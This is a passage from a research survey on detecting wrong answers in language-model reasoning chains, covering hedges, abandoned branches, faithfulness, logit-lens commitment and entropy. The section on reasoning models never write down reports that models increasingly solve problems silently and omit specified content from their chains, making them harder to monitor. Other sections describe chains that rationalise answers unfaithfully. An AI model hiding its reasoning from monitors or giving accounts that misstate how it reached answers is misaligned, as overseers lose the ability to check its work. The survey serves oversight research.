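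Much of the disagreement comes from which chains the studies compare. When they compare chains from different questions, long chains appear less reliable partly because hard questions need more steps and cause more errors. Devic and colleagues tested this explanation on 10,000 maths problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, and length still predicted errors better than chance within each level. But problems within a level can still vary in difficulty, and GPT-4o's ratings may not match what is difficult for another model.

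Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) used a stricter control in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 chains per question from each of ten reasoning models, subtracted the question's average from each chain's length and correctness, and correlated the differences. For most models, longer attempts at the same question were still more often wrong, especially on hard maths problems. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models did better with longer chains. So length partly reflects the attempt, not just the question, which fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that failing chains grow after they go wrong.

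Wrong chains can be longer than right ones within each model but shorter when chains from different models are compared. Suppose a strong model writes 60 sentences when it is right and 70 when it is wrong, while a weak model writes 30 and 40. On a question that only the strong model solves, the right chain has 60 sentences and the wrong one has 40. A model can also fail by stopping too soon, which may explain the results on programming tasks.

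### Hedges, doubt and stated confidence

Hedges are a weak sign of failure in most studies. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured the share of sentences in each chain that contained a hedge. More hedging went with lower accuracy, but the correlations were weak (−0.24 and −0.14 on Omni-MATH, −0.10 and −0.04 on Humanity's Last Exam). The median share was about 10 per cent on Omni-MATH and 20 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, so hedging also depends on how difficult the questions are.

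Particular words were more informative. Averaged over two models and both benchmarks, chains containing "guess" were right about two thirds as often as chains in general, and those containing "stuck" did almost as badly. The researchers tried a rule that rejects an answer if any of the five worst words appears in its chain. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1, the rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for the models' stated confidence. The rule's scores are probably inflated, because the researchers chose the words from chains on the same two benchmarks. Their longer list of 25 words also includes "four", "positions" and "combination", which suggest a topic more than doubt. DeepSeek-R1 solved 58 per cent of the discrete mathematics problems and 78 per cent of the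 algebra problems, so a word common in counting problems would predict failure without indicating anything about the attempt.

The absence of hedges may be more useful than their presence. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedge words h and words of checking v, such as "verify", and computed

HVR = h / (v + 1).

Doubt may matter less if the model then checks its work. Across seven models and three benchmarks, 96.1 per cent of the chains without a hedge ended in a right answer. About 80 per cent of all answers were right, so roughly three quarters of the chains with a hedge were right too. Chains without hedges made up 53.3 per cent of the total for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so for some models the absence of hedges is little use as a sign of a right answer. The researchers also had to build a separate word list for each model. The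 comparison is across questions, so the chains without hedges may simply come from easier ones.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning training made expressions of doubt three to seven times as common across 15 small open models. In the pooled data for text-only models, accuracy was 13.9 percentage points lower when a chain expressed doubt. To better separate the quality of an attempt from the effect of the question, the researchers sampled eight chains for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B and compared attempts at the same problem. The difference disappeared for the reasoning version (+0.6 points), but doubtful chains from the ordinary version were still 9.4 points less accurate. In reasoning models, then, doubt seems to reflect the question and the training more than the quality of the attempt.

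Chains in which the reasoning version corrected itself were 26.7 points more accurate than its other attempts at the same problem. But GPT-4o, which labelled the chains, could see the correct answer and may have been more likely to call a revision a correction when it led to that answer. The same problem affects the study's most impressive predictor, whether a chain's confidence matches the strength of its reasoning. A reader who doesn't know the answer could not apply these labels in the same way.

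Words such as "wait" are ambiguous even as signs of reconsideration. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found them both before and after the model's answer was settled. Some signs also change with the task. Controlling for the question, the model and the length of the chain, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found clearly more hedges in wrong chains on only one of its two tasks, and clearly more repetition only on the other. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), where models classified classroom conversations, "because" and "therefore" were more common in explanations of correct labels, and "might" and "think" were more common in explanations of incorrect ones.

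Readers have even less evidence of error when a model answers without a reasoning chain. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models put in their answers unprompted. Models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

Stated confidence is more useful for ranking answers than as a probability. Its average AUROC in the study by Pandey and colleagues was 0.745, compared with 0.751 for the hedge ratio and 0.696 for length. Combining it with the hedge ratio raised the score to 0.790, and combining it with length gave 0.775, but the difference between the two combinations was not statistically significant. Devic and colleagues also found that length and stated confidence worked better together in 110 of 120 tests on their larger models, so the two signs contain partly different information.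 But stated confidence can be far too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, it differed from actual accuracy by about 80 percentage points on average, and Theron's models were also overconfident at their first wrong step.

### Review and abandoned branches

Feng and colleagues suspected that length was a symptom of something else, namely lines of attack that the model tries and gives up. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a graph of steps and mark the abandoned ones, without access to the correct answer. The failed-step fraction is

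FSF = abandoned steps / all steps.

If a chain has 20 steps and abandons two branches of three steps each, the fraction of abandoned steps is 0.3. An abandoned step may be true, and a chain with a fraction of zero can still be wrong, as the tank chain is.

Among attempts at the same question, a higher failed-step fraction was associated with lower accuracy for all ten models, in both maths and science. Length and the share of text spent reviewing earlier work were less consistently related to accuracy. More review was usually associated with wrong answers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's maths chains were more accurate when they contained more review. The researchers then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the 2025 AIME and chose the one whose chain had the lowest failed-step fraction, which raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. Neither difficulty nor differences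 between models can explain the gain, because each choice was among answers to the same problem from the same model.

Feng and colleagues tested whether abandoned branches do harm. They took chains that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue eight times with the branch left in and eight times with it deleted. Deleting the last abandoned branch raised accuracy from 9.7 to 23.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5 to 27.3 per cent for GPT-oss-120B. Replacing the branch with a short summary helped slightly less. The experiment suggests that a failed idea still influences a model after the model drops it. However, the researchers did not test deleting an equally long sound passage, so some of the gain may come from a shorter text or an earlier restart.

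### From sentences to a transition matrix

A detector can also use the order of the sentences. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, did this with satisfiability problems. Such a problem consists of clauses about variables that are each true or false, and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. If so, the formula is satisfiable. Take the clauses "A or B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". A model might write:

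1. Let A and B both be true. (assignment)
2. The first two clauses hold. (verification)
3. The third clause fails. (verification)
4. So A has to be false instead. (backtracking)
5. Now all three clauses hold. (verification)
6. The formula is satisfiable. (finalisation)

The labels in brackets are the sentences' roles, which a program in the study assigns by matching patterns in the wording. Two further roles cover planning and everything else. To build the matrix, count how often role i comes directly before role j, call this N_ij, and divide by the number of times anything follows role i:

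P_ij = N_ij / Σ_k N_ik.

The six sentences give five transitions. Verification is followed once each by verification, backtracking and finalisation, so each gets a third.

| From | To verification | To backtracking | To finalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verification | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Transition entropy measures how much the next role varies. The verification row has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the other rows have zero entropy. Weighted by the number of transitions in each row, the average is 0.95 bits.

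Now suppose the model keeps A and B true and writes, one clause at a time, that all three clauses hold, although the third does not. It then adds that everything checks out and finalises. In this case, a verification step is followed by another three times out of four, and the average entropy falls to 0.65 bits. The matrix shows that the model kept checking and never went back, but not that its statement about the third clause was false.

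### Failed chains on satisfiable formulas

Sourav and Balwani tested five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used a solver to certify which formulas were satisfiable and to check every assignment the models proposed. They looked for difficulty levels at which a model solved 30 to 90 per cent of the formulas, since a model that nearly always succeeds or fails offers little to compare. They set aside chains that broke off, looped or gave no readable answer.

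The main result comes from 105 pairs in which Llama3-8B gave a wrong answer and Qwen3-14B a right one to the same formula under the same prompt. The wrong chains were less than half as long in characters, more repetitive and less varied. They began to finalise an answer 77.1 per cent of the way through, against 89.8 per cent for the right ones. Both groups mentioned about the same share of the clauses. The paper calls this pattern premature verification collapse, in which the model settles into repetitive checking and commits to an answer too early.

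The two chains in each of these pairs address the same formula but can come from different models, and Qwen3-14B solved over 90 per cent of the formulas at every level. The table also includes pairs from the same family and pairs in which Llama3-8B wrote both chains. Each cell lists the wrong chains first.

| Feature | Llama3-8B wrong, Qwen3-14B right | Llama3-8B wrong, Llama3-70B right | Llama3-8B wrong, Llama3-8B right |
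|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,294 / 7,936 | 3,555 / 2,284 | 3,449 / 3,208 |
| Verification sentences | 61% / 49% | 61% / 64% | 60% / 63% |
| Backtracking sentences | 4% / 2% | 4% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Rate of return to recent roles | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| Transition entropy | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.61 |

Within the Llama family, wrong chains were longer than right ones, and verification was slightly less common in them. Sourav and Balwani say that the greater repetition and lower entropy survive this comparison. These differences are statistically significant but tiny, and their direction varies when each model is compared only with itself. Only backtracking was more common in wrong chains for all three models tested this way. Llama3-8B's wrong chains had about 1.6 backtracking sentences each, and its right ones had about 0.8. Most of the collapse therefore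 seems to reflect how Llama3-8B's writing differs from Qwen3-14B's, rather than how failed attempts differ from successful ones.

The researchers also tested whether these features could identify wrong chains before the final answer. They set a threshold for each model on half the problems and applied it to increasingly long portions of the chains from the other half. The detector flagged 80.2 per cent of Llama3-8B's wrong chains before the final answer, with a median lead of 23 sentences. It flagged 78.2 per cent for OLMo2-13B but only 35.7 per cent for Llama3-70B, where the median lead was zero.

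The paper gives no false-alarm rates, and a detector that flagged four fifths of all chains at random would catch about as many of the wrong ones. False alarms may be common, because for Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B the detector's score separated right from wrong chains better than chance only near the end, yet most of its warnings came much earlier.

### Recognising the model instead of the error

*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) applied a similar idea to 44,662 chains from 12 reasoning models. It used the first three words of each sentence, such as "let me check" or "wait let me", to group sentences into seven functions, including inferring, hypothesising and backtracking. A small model trained on sequences of these functions predicted whether each chain's answer was right.

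The main measure is the within-problem AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same problem. The sequence model reached 0.701, compared with 0.603 for a count of sentences that begin with "wait" and 0.551 for length. It reached 0.605 with the first tenth of each chain and 0.664 with half of each chain. The models that had written the chains scored only 0.512 when they judged them.

This measure controls for problem difficulty, but the attempts at each problem come from different models, so a detector can improve its score by recognising a strong model's style. A classifier that used the functions and common phrases identified which of 12 models had written a chain in 79.9 per cent of cases. The early predictions may also depend partly on style, which is visible before much reasoning has taken place. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features are specific to particular models.

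The signs also depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems that most models solved, correct chains contained far more sentences that moved the solution forward than sentences that reconsidered it, and this difference alone separated correct from incorrect chains with an AUROC of 0.76. On problems that few models solved, the AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing. In a sample of science questions, 85.4 per cent of backtracking passages rechecked a single claim or calculation, and only 1.6 per cent abandoned the approach.

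### Searching for an assignment that does not exist

Sourav and Balwani found a clearer failure on unsatisfiable formulas, which no assignment of values makes true. To prove a formula unsatisfiable, a model has to rule out every assignment, for example by splitting the problem into cases and deriving a contradiction in each. Llama3-70B instead tended to propose values, check clauses and declare the formula satisfiable. Its accuracy was 52.6 per cent on satisfiable formulas and 15.9 per cent on unsatisfiable ones, and 80 per cent of its completed answers on unsatisfiable formulas wrongly called them satisfiable.

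Chains that made this mistake searched less for contradictions and spent more time checking assignments. With features related to the answer removed, the detector's AUROC was still between 0.795 and 0.905 for the three models tested. But it fell to between 0.507 and 0.570 when the detector used only the sentences before the answer, so the pattern helps to explain a failure afterwards and gives almost no warning of one.

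The researchers then ran Llama3-70B again on formulas it had wrongly called satisfiable. The model corrected 6 of 52 wrong answers when asked to try again from scratch, and 44 when told to split into cases and look for contradictions. With the second prompt, accuracy on the test set rose from 13.3 to 85 per cent. The share of sentences in which the model searched for contradictions rose from 6.6 to 11 per cent, which suggests that it changed its method.

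However, the prompt also stated that the formula "may be UNSAT" and told the model to try to prove it. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, so a model that just became more likely to give that answer would also have improved. A fair test would include satisfiable formulas and count how many correct answers the prompt makes wrong. It would also need a detector to choose which chains to rerun, because in this experiment the solver had already identified the wrong ones.

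## Chains whose text and answer do not match

Models sometimes reach the right answer after an error is planted in their chain, without correcting the error in the text. Most detectors treat an error in the chain as a sign that the answer is wrong, so they can raise false alarms in these cases. The chain may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer, in which case someone who reads the text correctly will still misunderstand the process.

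Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is separate from validity. Suppose a model reproduces the tank's final volume, 45 litres, from its training data, then writes out a correct calculation. The chain is valid but unfaithful. A reader can still accept the answer on the basis of the calculation, because if every step is true, nothing is missing and the steps lead to the stated answer, that answer is right however the model found it.

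An answer can be right even when a step in its chain is false. A reader who could check everything and judged each answer by its chain would therefore flag some right answers as wrong, but would not accept any wrong ones. Readers miss errors when they cannot check something, such as a gap in the argument, an unfamiliar fact or reasoning that the model never wrote down.

### Right answers with invalid steps

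In *ProcessBench*, more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, but those labels depend on human judgement. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic problems whose solutions a program can check step by step.

The problems come from a generator called iGSM, which imitates grade-school word problems. In one of them, each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. A further sentence about walruses is irrelevant. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 21 + 18 gives 16. The correct chain names each quantity and computes it from earlier ones:

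1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 16.
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 14.

The generator records which quantities each step needs. A program can therefore test whether the chain defines every name before using it, whether each step uses exactly the prescribed quantities, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the chain ends with the quantity in the question. A chain is valid if it passes all four checks. The program separately compares the final answer with the true one.

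The researchers trained a small model with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid chains without unnecessary steps. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several levels, including longer problems than those in training. The last column of the table shows how many of the invalid chains with right answers looked sound until the program compared them with the problem.

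| Operations | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid chain | Invalid chains that looked sound without the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

Two further training runs gave similar results at 23 operations, with invalid chains behind 32 and 29 per cent of the right answers. None of the invalid chains behind right answers failed the arithmetic check. Of the 750 at 23 operations, 352 did not follow the required format, for example because they used an undefined symbol, and 377 used a wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of these 377, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one or gave the same result. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

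These coincidences make the figure of 31.6 per cent a poor guide to ordinary mathematics. With only 23 possible values and many zeros, a chain can often use a wrong quantity and still reach the right answer. The program would also reject some steps that a sensible reader would accept, such as A + w in step 4 of the manatee problem, where A and Q are equal in the question. It is too lenient in other cases, because it does not check how a step combines its quantities. One chain passed all four checks with a wrong answer after multiplying the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile.

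Based on these counts, rejecting every answer whose chain failed the checks would catch 29 of 49 wrong answers at 15 operations and reject only 20 of 4,047 right ones. At 23 operations, it would catch 1,611 of 1,720 wrong answers but also reject 750 of 2,376 right ones, so nearly a third of the rejections would be false alarms. A checker that seems almost free of false alarms on familiar problems can therefore raise many on harder ones with the same rules.

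Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on chains taken from unrelated problems. It answered 82 per cent of the problems in the training range correctly without ever writing a valid chain. Once, it gave the right number of bones in a shark after a chain about canned peas. The chains did not help, since a model trained to answer without them got 88 per cent right. On problems with 15 operations, accuracy fell to 20 per cent for the model trained on unrelated chains and 25 per cent for the one trained without chains.

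Unreadable text can still help a model. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in about the first 30 per cent of the sentences in each training chain. The model trained on these chains solved 75 per cent of the 15-operation problems, although its own chains began with the same kind of scrambled text and none passed the checks. A reader who rejected every nonsensical chain from this model would have rejected mostly right answers. The researchers deliberately trained the models to write such chains, so the experiments show that these chains are possible, not that they are common.

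### Leaps in hard mathematics

Ordinary models can also give a right answer with an argument that does not support it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 215 problems with hard-to-guess answers from the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates. They tested six models, one ordinary and one reasoning model from each of three developers.

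One problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c such that

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, gave an example for n = 1. It then tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for n ≥ 2. The chain contains no such examination, although the answer, n = 1, is correct.

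To find these shortcuts, the researchers kept only chains with right answers and had a language model pick out the steps the written argument depended on. Another model answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of those steps, and people reviewed the steps it flagged. In all three pairs, the reasoning model took shortcuts less often than the ordinary one, by 17.1 percentage points overall. When models retried the problems where shortcuts had been confirmed, 65 per cent of the new chains contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8 per cent. Certain problems therefore seem to make shortcuts more likely.

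Arcuschin and colleagues call the shortcuts unfaithful partly because the strongest models classified them as clearly illogical when asked to judge their own chains. This is good evidence that the flaw can be detected from the text, but weaker evidence that the model was concealing something when it wrote the step. A model may notice a flaw more easily when it reads the step as someone else's work, as in Tsui's experiments.

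A flag on such a step is correct if the reader is judging the argument, which is faulty, but a false alarm if the reader is judging the answer, because the researchers had removed all wrong answers from this sample. When a model skips steps in the same way and reaches a wrong answer, the error may be in the skipped steps and never appear in the text. A reader who assumes that "careful examination" describes work the model did would miss that error, so it is safer to treat the sentence as a claim that still needs a proof.

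### Coherent arguments for contradictory answers

A chain can also rest on facts that the reader cannot check. Arcuschin and colleagues tested this with 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. In each pair, the correct answer to exactly one question is yes. The models answered every question ten times in separate conversations.

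For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The reason it gave was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no again, on the grounds that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other. Across 200 answers to each question, it answered no to the first 99 per cent of the time and to the second 63 per cent of the time.

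The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model answered one question correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other and its errors followed a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. The table shows the rates they report for ten of the models.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
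| Llama 3.1 70B, before training to follow instructions | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking matters more than the rates themselves. The lowest rates are also hard to interpret, because the researchers estimate that about 2 per cent of the questions are still ambiguous, which could account for much of a rate below 1 per cent. When they collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 per cent of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria. More reasoning did not always lower the rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate with a limit of 64,000 tokens, apparently because it invented reasons for answers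 to questions it had previously declined to answer.

According to the paper, these mismatches arise because a model leans towards yes or no before it starts to reason and then finds an argument to fit. Probes detected traces of this leaning in the hidden states before the chain began. Word order might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and in a median of 52 per cent of unfaithful pairs, only the facts were inconsistent, such as two release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18 per cent, the model used the same facts and changed the argument, which a difference in recall cannot explain.

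One of the two chains in an unfaithful pair is usually wrong, and a reader who knows the facts can often see why. The second argument about the salt flat, for example, gets the geography wrong. But a reader who doesn't know when a film came out would miss the error in a chain that gives a false date and reasons correctly from it. Asking the question in reverse takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals. This test can show that at least one answer is wrong but not which one, and it misses errors the model makes consistently.

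Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains are better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. This is sensible for chains that depend on unchecked facts or skip steps. The reverse is true for a complete calculation that the reader can verify, because a valid derivation shows that the answer is correct, but a faulty one may still reach the right answer.

### Text that continues after the answer has settled

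Even a chain with no false steps can mislead readers about when the model settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the text with an estimate of that moment based on the model's internals. The study tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems.

The estimate uses the logit lens, a method that converts a hidden state from any layer into probabilities for the next token, as the model itself does with the last layer. At the end of each step, the researchers read off the probability of the right answer and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. They also recorded whether the right answer had appeared in the text by then. If c_t is 1 when the model counts as committed at step t, and a_t is 1 when the answer has appeared, then for a chain of T steps

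agreement = (number of steps where c_t = a_t) / T.

Suppose a model solves the tank problem in five steps. The measure registers commitment to 45 from step 2 on, but the text first mentions 45 in step 5. The two match at only two of the five steps, 1 and 5, so the agreement is 0.4.

Average agreement was 61.9 per cent. It varied more between types of problem than between models. The lowest figure was 4.4 per cent, for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems on graphs, and the highest was 91.6 per cent, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 signs of mismatch into five overlapping types. In 58.0 per cent of them, the text and the measure disagreed while the probability of the right answer changed by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. They call these confabulated steps and interpret them as deliberation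 that continues after the model has settled on an answer.

The definition does not quite support this interpretation, because it requires a mismatch and a steady probability but not commitment. A step also qualifies if the right answer has appeared in the text while its measured probability stays low. This may be common in multiple-choice questions, where a chain can mention the right option before choosing it. On MMLU-Pro, the answer tended to appear in the text before the measure registered commitment. About 85 per cent of confabulated steps came from chains in which the measure did not register commitment at least two steps before the answer appeared in the text. The 58.0 per cent is therefore better read as the share of mismatches in which the probability hardly changed.

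The measure has two other weaknesses as an estimate of commitment. It tracks only the right answer, so it cannot detect commitment to a wrong one. If a model settles on 40 litres at once and never mentions 45, both labels stay at zero and agree perfectly. The measure also depends on whether the model is about to write the answer. In one chain, Qwen2.5-14B used an inequality to show that an expression is at least 16. That step completed the mathematical work, but the probability of 16 was still 0.00 after it and rose to 1.00 only when the next step stated the minimum. Changing the threshold of 0.3 made almost no difference to the average and cannot correct either weakness.

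A closer analysis of 314 chains gives some support to the idea of continued deliberation. The chains contained 1,704 confabulated steps, during which the probability of the right answer averaged 0.851 and the preferred answer never changed. But the researchers had selected steps where the probability was steady, which partly explains this stability, and a genuine check that confirmed a right answer would produce the same pattern.

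Experiments that alter the text give more convincing evidence. Replacing confabulated steps with unrelated text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting the chain at a confabulated step also left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. At least some of the confabulated text therefore has little effect on the answer.

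When a model's answer does not depend on its written reasoning, an error in that reasoning can be harmless, and a reader who rejects the answer because of it raises a false alarm. A reader can also miss a real error if reassured that the model "checked" its work. In these cases, a written check that finds no problem is weak evidence unless the reader verifies it independently.

In other chains, the text and the hidden states indicate different answers. On a physics question, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right option a probability of at least 0.89 through all 15 steps, but its written calculation gave 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.58. The model then wrote that this matched none of the options. A text-only detector would be right to reject the calculation, but it could not tell that the model favoured the right option.

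Li and colleagues also report that agreement tended to be lower where writing a chain improved accuracy the most, but this result depends on ProsQA. The correlation is −0.42 with ProsQA and +0.09 without it. If the negative correlation held more generally, chains would be least informative where they improve accuracy the most.

### Reasoning that models never write down

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make leading models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any steps, even when the problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified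 content out of their chains when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. The researchers expect chains to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. These tests measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning, or when told to omit something, not how often they leave out reasoning in ordinary use.

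A model that can solve a problem in its hidden states can also make mistakes there, as in the two-sentence version of the tank chain. The reader then has to solve the problem to catch the error, which is more difficult for harder problems. The written steps remain informative when a problem is too long for the model to solve without them. The small models trained by Puduppully and colleagues began to need written steps before problems reached 15 simple operations, whereas GPT-6 Astra can do much of a competition problem without writing anything.

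## Detectors that read token probabilities and hidden states

Reasoning that a model never writes down may leave traces in its token probabilities and hidden states. Some commercial services return the probabilities of the tokens their models write, but reading hidden states requires a copy of the model, so nearly all research on hidden states uses open models.

### Three scores that need no training

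The simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens in a step or chain. For tokens x₁ to x_T,

L = (1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

The average log-probability of the tokens, L, is zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and falls as the text becomes less likely. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is exp(−L) and carries the same information. Averaging removes the penalty that multiplying token probabilities puts on long chains, but it can hide one doubtful token. Suppose a step has 20 tokens, and the model gave 19 of them a probability of 0.99 and the decisive one 0.5. The average is the same as if every token had a probability of about 0.957, so the step gets a high confidence score despite the doubtful token.

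Token entropy, unlike log-probability, does not depend on which token the program picked. At position t it is

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v).

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Detectors usually average H_t over a step or a chain.

Agreement can be measured without token probabilities, by asking the model the same question several times. It is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. Suppose eight attempts at the tank problem give 45 litres five times, 40 litres twice and 48 litres once. Agreement is then 5/8, or 0.625. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups, which here is 1.30 bits.

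Self-consistency samples several reasoning chains and returns the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over 40 chains raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K. Voting can succeed even if most attempts are wrong, provided that the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the right answer is 45, and it comes up in 30 per cent of attempts. If no other answer comes up in more than 10 per cent, a large vote almost always returns 45. But if 40 comes up in half of them, a large vote almost always returns 40, so voting is less accurate than a single attempt. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems it gave to small models. Two easily computed signals from a few samples could not identify those problems in advance.

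Token probabilities are also a weak guide to whether a reasoning chain is right. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several scores separated right from wrong chains. The table compares the AUROC of entropy and a linear probe for two reasoning models.

| Question set | R1-Llama-8B, entropy | R1-Llama-8B, probe | Qwen3-4B, entropy | Qwen3-4B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
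| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| MATH | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| TheoremQA (university theorems) | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Fables (morals of stories) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which entropy does not need. An AUROC of 0.33 is worse than guessing, because on that set the wrong chains tended to have lower entropy than the right ones. The relationship between log-probability and correctness can also reverse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. A high log-probability for the answer indicated a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. Anyone who set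 a threshold in one mode and used it in the other would tend to reject right answers.

### Why entropy spikes rarely identify an error

Entropy rises at errors. Zhu and colleagues found spikes where failures began, and *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) found higher entropy at wrong predictions than at right ones on tasks that require many repeated steps. In both cases, the researchers already knew where the errors were. A detector has to infer errors from spikes, and most spikes have a harmless cause.

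*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that models write most tokens with low entropy, and that the exceptions are often connecting words such as "however", "thus" and "since", where the model can change the direction of the argument or just its phrasing. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) took the 5 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each chain and kept the places where they clustered. Words such as "wait", "check" and "hold" were common there. A threshold like this marks 50 tokens in every chain of 1,000, even if the chain has no errors. In the examples in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), high entropy marked decision points in both right and wrong chains, while word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy.

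Low entropy does not guarantee that a step is correct either. If a model assigns high probability to the misreading that the pump removes a quarter of the original 80 litres each time, entropy does not spike when it writes the error. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that high entropy can mean useful exploration or confusion, and that low entropy can mean a sound conclusion or an early commitment to a wrong one.

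These ambiguities help explain the poor results for single steps. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used entropy to separate wrong from right steps by Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.54 on logical expressions, 0.60 on arithmetic and 0.57 on GSM8K.

How entropy changes over a whole chain may be more informative than any single spike. In *ERR+* (2026), the running average of entropy fell after an early exploratory phase in correct chains and fell less in incorrect ones. Hard questions could produce the same difference by keeping a model uncertain for longer.

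Another option is to compare two models. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) measured how much a base model's token probabilities differed from a stronger reasoning model's. Large disagreements were few, came early and tended to fall in planning steps. Their size predicted wrong final answers. But this method requires a model that is better at the task, which could solve the problem itself.

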